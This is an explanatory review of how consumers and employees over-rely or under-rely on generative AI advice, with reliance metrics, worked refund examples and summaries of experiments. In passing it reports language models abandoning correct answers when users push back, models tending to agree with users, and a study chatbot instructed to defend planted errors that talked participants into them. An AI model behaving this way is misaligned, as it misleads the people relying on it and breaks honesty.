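# Over-reliance and under-reliance on generative AI in decisions that affect consumers

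## How consumers, employees and generative AI share a decision, and how reliance is measured

Generative AI models produce text and other content on request. Banks, shops, insurers and financial advisers increasingly use them to deal with consumers, often with a person involved. A shared decision is one that affects a consumer and that a generative AI model and at least one person both contribute to. Over-reliance means following an incorrect AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Researchers disagree about what the main failure is. Some think people follow AI too readily, some think people discount it too readily, and others think the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones matters more than how often people follow them.

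### One refund request, three arrangements

Suppose a customer's kettle stops working 50 days after she bought it. The shop refunds faulty goods for 60 days and unwanted goods for 30 days, so it owes her a refund. A model that mixes up the two limits will produce the wrong answer.

She may start by asking a chatbot whether she can get her money back. Here AI advises the consumer, so she is the one who may over-rely or under-rely on it. She over-relies if the chatbot wrongly gives the 30-day limit and she believes it and throws the kettle away. She under-relies if it correctly gives the 60-day limit but she dismisses it because she assumes chatbots get such things wrong. Either way she loses the refund, and the shop may never learn of the mistake because she never makes a claim.

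She may instead go to the counter, where a front-line employee (one who deals directly with consumers) types the details into an AI assistant and reads its recommendation. An employee who refuses the refund because the assistant recommended refusal has over-relied, and one who overrides a correct recommendation to pay has under-relied. The customer bears the result and can accept or dispute the employee's answer, but she may not see the assistant's output or know that it exists.

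The shop may instead let the system grant or refuse refunds by itself, while a person supervises it or passes on the result. A supervisor over-relies by approving wrong refusals and under-relies by reversing correct decisions. An employee who only reads the refusal aloud is harder to classify. If that employee has no discretion, meaning no real authority to depart from the system's result, repeating a wrong refusal is not evidence of the employee's judgment, and calling it over-reliance would blame the wrong person. The customer can still over-rely by accepting the wrong refusal, or under-rely by disregarding a correct explanation of why she does not qualify.

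Over-reliance does not always hurt the consumer. When an employee follows a wrong recommendation to pay a customer, the shop loses money and the customer gains. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe whether a person followed a wrong output or rejected a right one, regardless of who pays for the error.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on an AI output, which is a behaviour that an observer can record. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish the two with the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best available choice, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

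Trust tends to go with reliance, but only loosely. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in an AI system and how often they agreed with its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions for which the paper gives figures, although in one it was too weak to distinguish from zero. This suggests that differences between the groups produced much of the overall correlation, which makes the 0.425 a poor guide to what any one person will do.

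People can also rely heavily on AI systems they do not trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who expected AI systems to invent facts and reason shallowly but still relied on them heavily. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that this combination occurs, but not how common it is among bank customers. An employee at the refund counter might similarly think little of the assistant but follow it because twelve people are waiting. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence as reasons why trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

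A survey in which consumers say they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they ignore it. A trust score also does not show whether the trust is deserved. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, says a short trust questionnaire is useful for studying whether trust changes with evidence about a system's performance, but warns that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

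### The judge-advisor design

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Psychologists who studied advice between people solved this with the judge-advisor design. The person deciding, called the "judge", makes a first judgment alone, sees advice from an "advisor", and then makes a final judgment. In studies of AI, a model is the advisor.

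When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Say an employee thinks that a fair partial refund is £40, the AI output proposes £60, and the employee settles on £50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, which means that the employee moved half of the way. A value of 0 means that the employee ignored the advice and a value of 1 that the employee adopted it in full. The formula has no value when the advice equals the first judgment. It also contains no information about the right answer. If the fair refund was £60, the employee under-relied, and if it was £40, the employee should not have moved at all. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of measurement in this field, prints the fraction upside down, which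 would turn the 0.5 into 2.)

For yes-or-no decisions, the first judgment, the advice and the final judgment can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave those out, because a person who began with "refund", read "refund" and ended with "refund" may have relied on the AI or may have paid no attention to it. The remaining four are informative:

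- The person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched. This is correct reliance on the AI.
- The person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person did not switch. This is under-reliance.
- The person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person did not switch. This is correct self-reliance.
- The person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. This is over-reliance.

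Two ratios measure how appropriately a person relies on AI advice. Relative AI reliance is the number of times the person switched to correct advice, divided by the number of cases in which their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the number of times the person kept a correct answer, divided by the number of cases in which their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always made the right choice between their own answer and the advice would score 1 on each. Subtracting the first ratio from 1 gives the rate of under-reliance, and subtracting the second from 1 gives the rate of over-reliance.

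Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, and after each one saw a prediction from a text classifier (an older kind of model that sorts text but doesn't generate it) and could change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the predictions were right. Participants who saw only the prediction corrected a wrong answer after right advice 29.6% of the time, and kept a right answer despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time. Among those who also saw the words that had influenced the classifier, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, even though seeing the influential words made people follow right advice more often.

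Without explanations, participants switched to the advice 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They were reluctant to switch at all, and the quality of the advice made hardly any difference. The 71.9% is therefore weak evidence that people could tell when the advice was wrong, which is how the authors interpret it. A high score on one ratio means little without the other.

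### A worked example

Take 100 yes-or-no refund cases in which the employee's first judgment and the AI output disagree. The numbers are invented. Since there are only two possible answers, one side must be right in each case. The AI is right in 70 and the employee in 30. The employee then makes a final decision:

| | Employee switches to the AI's answer | Employee keeps the first judgment | Total |
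|---|---|---|---|
| AI output right | 49 (final decision right) | 21 (final decision wrong) | 70 |
| AI output wrong | 12 (final decision wrong) | 18 (final decision right) | 30 |

Under-reliance is 21/70, or 30%. Over-reliance is 12/30, or 40%. The final decision is right in 49 + 18 = 67 cases.

Whether 67 is a good result depends on the comparison. Had the employee ignored the AI, only 30 decisions would have been right, so the advice helped a great deal. Had the employee followed the AI every time, 70 would have been right, so the shop got three more wrong decisions by letting the employee choose. Both statements are true of the same table. (An employee who is right in only 30 of these cases need not be a bad one. The easy requests, on which employee and AI agree, are not among the 100.)

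The employee could partly tell right outputs from wrong ones, following 70% of the right ones and only 40% of the wrong ones. Switching in 61 cases picked at random would give about 54 right decisions on average. The employee made 13 more right decisions than that, but still fewer than if they had followed every output.

An employee who still follows right advice 70% of the time must resist more than 70% of wrong advice to beat blind following, compared with the 60% in the table. Following right advice at that rate yields 49 right decisions and loses 21 that blind following would have got right. The employee can make up for those 21 only by resisting wrong advice. Resisting 21 of the 30 pieces of wrong advice gives a tie at 70 right decisions, so the employee must resist at least 22 to do better.

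In general, let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, *a* the share of right advice that the employee follows, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the employee resists. The share of right final decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. This exceeds *p* only when

*r* > *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)

With *p* and *a* both at 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.7. The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, an employee who follows right advice 70% of the time rejects 27 right outputs and has only 10 errors to catch. Even an employee who caught all 10 errors would have to follow more than 80 of the 90 right outputs to do better than the AI alone.

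Schoeffer and colleagues derive similar limits for all the recommendations a person receives, including those the person would have agreed with anyway. They focus on the adherence rate, the share of recommendations the person follows. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if the person rejects exactly the wrong recommendations, and 40% if every recommendation they reject is right. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones would expect 58%. A company that reports only that its staff accept 70% of AI suggestions has therefore disclosed very little about the quality of its decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability of following the AI, and separates the loss from following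 it too much or too little from the loss that arises because people cannot tell which recommendations to follow.

The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. In the table, over-reliance (40%) is a bigger problem than under-reliance (30%) when each error is divided by the cases in which it could have happened. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides both by all of the disagreements, which gives 12% over-reliance and 21% under-reliance, so under-reliance now appears to be the bigger problem. Schoeffer and colleagues instead define under-reliance by the overall balance: a person under-relies when the adherence rate is lower than the AI's accuracy. The employee would under-rely by this definition, because the adherence rate across these 100 disagreements is 61% and the AI's accuracy is 70%, even though 12 of the cases are over-reliance. Anyone comparing percentages from two studies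 needs to check what each one was divided by.

### Studies that record no first judgment

In some experiments, participants see the case and the AI output together, and researchers record only the final decision. This design shows how often people agree with wrong outputs, but it cannot separate those whom the AI misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

The refund example can be extended with another 100 cases in which the employee and the AI agree from the start, both right in 80 and both wrong in 20, and the employee always keeps the shared answer. A researcher who sees only final decisions would count 50 wrong outputs, 32 of which the employee appears to have followed, and report over-reliance of 64%. The researcher would also count 150 right outputs, 21 of which the employee rejected, and report under-reliance of 14%. With first judgments recorded, the figures were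 40% and 30%. The employee's behaviour is the same, but the apparent problem has shifted from a mixture of both errors to severe over-reliance.

The 64% is the share of wrong outputs that end in wrong decisions. It does not measure the AI's influence, but the customer with the broken kettle may care about it more than about whether the employee would have refused her anyway.

Both approaches are common. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or related quantities. Twenty used a process with two or more steps and four used a single step, with some papers using both. Ten papers scored people only on whether they followed right outputs and rejected wrong ones, even though some of these papers had also collected first judgments. Another ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies the technology's influence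 as beneficial or harmful. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used the two-step method with a disease-screening tool. They agree that reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgment and the advice coincide.

People asked for a first judgment may anchor on it, which would make them seem less willing to take advice than they are at work. Many real decisions also never include an independent human judgment, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues study the single-step arrangement. A refund clerk usually opens the case with the recommendation already on the screen, and a consumer who asks a chatbot about refund rules often has no opinion yet. A two-step experiment therefore isolates the influence of advice in a situation that may be rare in practice. The experiments are also limited because 20 of the 22 papers used participants without relevant expertise,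 mostly online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

### What generative output changes

All of these formulas require an output that a person either accepts or rejects, and a right answer to score it against. A generated reply to the customer with the kettle might run to four paragraphs, state the 60-day limit correctly, give the wrong returns address and leave out that the shop pays for postage. An employee who keeps the time limit, corrects the address and misses the omission has relied correctly, rejected an error and over-relied in the same email. Raees and Papangelis found measures for this kind of output highly underexplored. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes the same difficulty with essays, which have no discrete recommendation to accept and no simple signal of correctness.

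One response is to judge how a person decides when to rely on the AI, instead of judging each result. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu recommend this for generative AI in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft research synthesis, and take the idea from Fok and Weld. Reliance counts as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that task, even if it turns out to be wrong this time. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and most people would call that sensible whatever the result. This approach is fair to the employee but less useful to a customer who is wrongly refused a refund, and it requires someone to know how accurate the model is on refund requests in particular.

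Another response is to measure how much of the AI's text ends up in the final text. This requires a comparison with text written without the AI, which is the equivalent of a first judgment. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two short pieces about an O. Henry story, with and without an AI suggestion, and scored every piece for similarity to the suggestion. On a measure of meaning, pieces by people who had seen the suggestion scored 0.676. Pieces by people who had never seen it scored 0.642, because everyone was writing about the same story, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, 0.676 would look like heavy borrowing. Measures of shared wording, structure and sentiment showed clearer increases. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) avoids a related error by not crediting the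 AI with material that the participant had already put into the prompt. Welzel and Vincent also distinguish "adoption" from over-reliance, because copying a correct sentence is not a mistake and their suggestions contained no errors.

People can also question a generated answer, which they cannot do with a bare score or a yes-or-no recommendation. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 exchanges in which users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, drawn from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The other 71.3% cannot be counted as over-reliance, because the logs do not show whether the answers were right, whether users looked the matter up elsewhere, or what they privately believed. Asking the model again is also an imperfect check. Passi and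 colleagues cite research in which language models apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones when users challenged them, so a customer who asks "Are you sure?" about a correct refund limit may be given a wrong one.

Wrong answers are also as fluent as right ones. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, partly because checking a long answer takes effort. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers in the conversations they studied, while 1.33% of the answers contained a web address that the user could open. The software made a fair number of mistakes, but after correction for them, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

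Omissions are especially hard to see in fluent text. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. In one experiment, 200 participants could request advice from a generative model, and in another, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 participants received it. They had removed one key planning step from every AI answer so that they could look for a definite error in an open-ended task. Participants who chose to take the advice, or who stayed closer to its wording, wrote more detailed plans but tended to leave out the missing step. In the randomised experiment, seeing the advice also raised participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves.

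## The view that people follow AI too readily

Some researchers think the main failure in shared decisions is that people accept wrong AI outputs they could have caught. The concern began with machines much older than generative AI.

### Misuse and disuse of automation

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished two mistakes operators make with automated systems. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead operators to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is under-reliance, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their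 potential benefits.

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) say that operators often misuse automation, by relying on it too much, and often disuse it, by relying on it too little. This early work did not treat misuse as the bigger problem.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of commission, such as when a refund clerk refuses a valid claim because an AI assistant recommended refusing it. It can also cause errors of omission, such as when the clerk overlooks a fault in a returned kettle because the assistant didn't mention it.

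*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment with money at stake in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it, even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often harmed other people as well as the person taking the advice.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, want over-reliance to be a central concern of language-model research. Their definition covers accepting wrong outputs and delegating decisions that a person should make. They think language models carry a greater risk than earlier automation, partly because a single system answers questions on almost everything. Someone who gets good recipes from a chatbot may assume it is equally good on refund rules.

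They also respond to the objection that there is little evidence of widespread harm, which they say is partly because good measures are lacking. But without good measures, the problem could as easily be small as large. They argue more convincingly for precaution, on the grounds that people lose skills or become dependent slowly, and the damage may be hard to undo by the time the evidence is clear.

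### Effort and fluency

Accepting an answer takes far less time and attention than checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept an output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process, even if they aren't particularly inclined to trust the model. To check the chatbot's answer, the customer with the broken kettle would have to find and read the shop's returns policy, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid.

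In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in people's on-screen behaviour. They recruited 77 participants from two universities to use a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival items, summarise a 700-word article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. In the trip-planning task, participants who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the result. Those who kept few errors pasted one to three times, sometimes revised the text, and were more likely to read the task through before turning to the chatbot.

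Copying text without editing it almost necessarily preserves its errors, so this finding describes over-reliance more than it explains it. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the model. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour may have been a reasonable way to manage time.

The second mechanism is that people often take fluency as a sign of accuracy, as Passi and colleagues reported. Training can make this worse because developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and in research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, raters often preferred confident-sounding responses whether or not they were correct. Models also tend to agree with users, which gives users less reason to check the answers.

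Liu and colleagues found that nine participants in the survival task paused, questioned the chatbot's confident answers and then accepted its wrong ranking. One planted explanation was that matches are crucial for survival on the moon, and participants' questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant wrote that they had argued with the chatbot and "it convinced me." The researchers had instructed the model to defend its errors, so not every chatbot would respond this way.

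### Confidence and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They ran three experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

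Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, at random, with a short justification. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was accurate and 31.5% where it was not. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

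The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake these questions tend to produce, so some participants would have made it anyway. The comparison with the group that worked alone is better evidence. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' accuracy was 14.3 points lower than that group's, although they opened the chat on only 52.8% of those questions. If an unopened chat window made no difference, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points when participants consulted the chatbot.

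Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence by nearly 12 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, but accuracy by only about 5 points. The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, so participants with access got roughly 51% of questions right overall. Those who received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

The other two experiments varied the conditions. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy, but participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). This is evidence against the idea that people follow wrong outputs mainly because they lack time to check, although a pooled analysis of all three experiments found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to correct it.

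Money and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who had neither, and followed slightly more of the right ones. So people can check more carefully when they have a reason to, but even then they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it is unclear which helped. A bank customer has money at stake but rarely finds out immediately whether the chatbot was right.

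### Responsibility

People may also check less because they feel they share responsibility with the machine. This should matter most for employees, who might stop checking if they think the assistant will take part of the blame, but there is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. Those more inclined to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the verdict, spent less time on the explanation and reported relying on the AI more.

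These correlations do not show that participants felt less responsible or followed more wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues say that people typically over-rely on AI without intending to offload responsibility.

### Choosing a car with a language model

The most direct evidence about consumers comes from Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and asked them to imagine running an urban delivery service. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two sport utility vehicles. The correct choice was the one with more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) relative to its length.

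The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either a traditional search engine, which returned links, or a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered in sentences. They chose the final task, about the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model tended to get it wrong, often giving the cargo space with the seats up.

| | Traditional search | Language-model search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
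| Correct choices, final task | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the first four tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. On the final task, the 51 people who used the model relied on it completely. The 27 who received an incorrect response all chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 (47%) who received correct information all chose the right one. None of the 27 tried to refine the question or check a measurement.

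Whether people got a correct answer depended largely on how they worded the question. Among those who asked only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had usually reworded it. All 11 people who made four or more queries received correct information. People who got wrong answers rated their results about as reliable as people who got right ones did, so they apparently did not notice the errors.

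The study did not record participants' initial judgments, but randomly assigning them to a chatbot or traditional search largely makes up for that, because those who used traditional search for the same task were right 93% of the time. The study is weaker evidence of how often chatbots mislead car buyers now, because the researchers ran it in 2023 with a model that could not look anything up or link to its sources, and newer tools do both.

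In a second experiment, they tested whether a warning would help. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and the researchers used these probabilities to colour the vehicle measurements in its answers. They switched to the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not provide the probabilities. One group of participants saw red highlighting on measurements with a probability of 50% or less, another also saw green on the rest, and a third saw plain text. The experiment had 120 participants and three tasks, and the model again tended to err on the last task.

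On the last task, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% with red and green highlighting. Highlighting helped mainly by leading people to make follow-up queries. In the plain-text group, 19 people began the second and third tasks by asking for the full comparison in one query. All 19 got the second task right and the third wrong, and only two made a useful follow-up query in either task. In the two highlighting groups, 5 of the 24 people who began the second task this way made a useful follow-up query, as did 15 of 31 on the third task, where a follow-up was more necessary.

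The experiment's conditions favoured the highlighting, because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. Red therefore usually marked a real error, and a second query usually produced the right figure. The experiment shows that many people respond to an accurate warning, although more than 40% of participants still chose wrongly. It does not establish that a model's own probabilities can provide such a warning for ordinary shopping questions.

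### When following without checking is sensible

If a model is usually right, following it without checking can be a good policy. In the 100-case refund example, the employee would have made three more correct decisions by following every output. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" when the system is statistically better than the person.

How accurate the model must be depends on how well people would do without it. People who worked alone on the reasoning test were right 46% of the time, so a chatbot that was right on half of the questions was still slightly better than no help. Car buyers who used traditional search were right about 93% of the time, so a buyer who accepts everything the model produces will choose more accurately only if the model is right more than 93% of the time. The buyer would still save nearly two minutes per comparison,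 which might justify a few extra mistakes when choosing a kettle but probably not when choosing a car.

A related objection is that the researchers selected or created the errors in these studies. Spatharioti and colleagues selected a vehicle that the model got wrong, Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers to half of the questions, and Liu and colleagues planted errors and told the model to defend them. These studies measure how often people follow a wrong output but not how often they receive one, and harm depends on both. If 80% of customers who receive a wrong refund limit follow it, a chatbot that gives it to 20% of customers misleads 160 in every thousand, while one that gives it to 2% misleads 16.

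This is a good reason not to treat the experimental figures as estimates of harm to consumers, but it does not show that the underlying behaviour is harmless. Planted errors could even make people more careful than usual, because someone who sees frequent mistakes has more reason to check than someone who has seen a hundred good answers.

People who follow the model as a policy also need some idea of how accurate it is on the question at hand. Participants could not tell from four correct answers about other cars whether the model was right about the 4Runner. Errors can also repeat across customers. The researchers had set the GPT-3.5 tool to give the same response to the same query, so everyone who pasted in the same question got the same wrong answer. Consumer chatbots vary their wording more, but a systematic mistake about a shop's returns policy could still reach far more customers than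 one misinformed employee would. People can also check selectively, since red highlighting prompted many of them to check the doubtful figures.

Ibrahim and colleagues expect over-reliance to persist as AI improves, because errors become harder to detect when outputs are more convincing. That is a reason to keep measuring it, but total harm could still fall. Suppose a model's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, while the share of errors that people follow rises from 80% to 100%. The number of people misled would then fall from 80 per thousand to 10.

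People who know an AI tool's error rate may still choose poorly whether to use it. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) asked 508 people to colour 225 squares in a paint-by-numbers task as quickly as possible. Participants did the task once by hand and once with a simulated generative AI tool, which filled in the squares after a wait and left them to correct its mistakes. The researchers told participants the waiting time and error rate, then asked for the longest wait and the highest error rate they would accept in another round. They compared the answers with each person's own speed. For example, someone who needed 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes should have accepted any wait of less than 130 seconds.

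Over-reliance in this study meant using the tool when working by hand would have been faster. It was most common when the tool was quick but got 50% to 75% of the squares wrong, and when it was accurate but took two minutes or more. Two-thirds of the participants said they had estimated the times, but their choices were only slightly better than the others'. About a quarter mentioned enjoyment or effort, so some slower choices may have been preferences rather than mistakes.

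The same people also turned down help that would have saved them time, a pattern Qiao and colleagues call the "gulf of impatience". They did so especially when the tool had an error rate of 5% to 15% and a wait of 25 to 100 seconds. When the researchers specified a wait under 30 seconds and asked participants what error rate they would tolerate, the participants were too reluctant to use the tool at almost every error rate.

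## The view that people discount AI too readily

Other researchers worry more about the reverse error, in which people waste good advice because it comes from a machine.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

In the 100-case refund example, the employee rejected more right outputs than wrong ones. Participants in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues also missed most of their chances to correct a wrong answer. Employees who don't use AI suggestions may be missing the same kind of help.

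The cost of discounting advice also rises as models improve. Say an insurance employee estimates repair bills with a typical error (standard deviation) of £10, then sees an AI estimate. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If *h* is the human's typical error and *m* is the model's, the weight of advice that makes the final estimate most accurate is

best weight = *h*² / (*h*² + *m*²)

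The table compares that weight with a fixed weight of 0.37.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0.50 | £7.07 | £7.31 |
| £5 | 0.80 | £4.47 | £6.57 |
| £2 | 0.96 | £1.96 | £6.34 |

An employee who moves 37% of the way toward the AI's estimate loses almost no accuracy if the AI is only as accurate as they are. But if the AI's typical error is £2, the employee's error will be more than three times what it could have been.

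The 37% comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So people do respond to signs of quality, but they give even an adviser who sounds good less than half of the weight. This supports the claim that people waste good advice, but it does not show that they do so because the advice comes from a machine, since the meta-analysis covers advice in general. To test for a bias against machines, researchers have to compare AI with an equally good human adviser.

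### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. The best-known evidence is the forecasting research that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, which found that people react more strongly to an algorithm's errors than to a human's, even when the two perform equally well. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, among people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

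Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, argue that some earlier studies favoured the human by giving participants less information about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy. In their experiment, 211 UK adults imagined investing a tenth of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. A table showed participants the estimated return from each option (3% or 21%) and whether they would keep the final say. The researchers varied these independently, so the human was the better option as often as the algorithm.

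Across three experiments about investing and dating, with 841 participants, Schaap and colleagues found that people cared about both control and results, and found little sign of an automatic dislike of algorithms. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, slightly on the human side of the midpoint, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The choices were hypothetical, and real investors rarely get such a clear comparison. But the experiments suggest that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a reaction to losing control, and that people might react the same way if a human broker took control.

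### Rating AI advice and acting on it

In *Generative AI*, a special issue of an American Marketing Association journal, Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman try to reconcile the conflicting results. They distinguish between bystanders, who evaluate content from AI or a person without having to act on it, and decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice, which they call the "human superiority effect". This preference was weaker when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

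The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a short summary of the paper, uses health plans as an example. People are more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommends, but they rate AI-generated plans just as highly when they don't have to follow them. Similarly, a shop's customers could rate its chatbot's answers as highly as its staff's but act on the chatbot's less often. The preference for humans should also be relatively strong in decisions about one's own money or health, because those decisions are personally relevant.

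*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21, where *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who dealt with a human would respond more favourably than one who dealt with AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. The paper adds that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

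An average this small can hide large differences between tasks. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), which covers 163 studies and 82,078 people, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a personal approach. When both conditions held, people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (*d* = −0.50). According to an MIT Sloan summary, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task called for personalisation. The analysis therefore shows that aversion follows people's general impression of what AI does well. The aversion is reasonable if that impression is accurate, but an outdated impression will lead people to reject good advice.

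Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 studies that compared customers' responses to human employees with their responses to robots, chatbots or algorithms. Overall, customers responded slightly less favourably to the machines, with a correlation of −0.127, or roughly −0.26 on the *d* scale. They also reported weaker intentions to use the machines or to deal with the firms that used them. But when researchers recorded what customers did, such as whether they chose or bought something, the differences were close to zero and not statistically significant.

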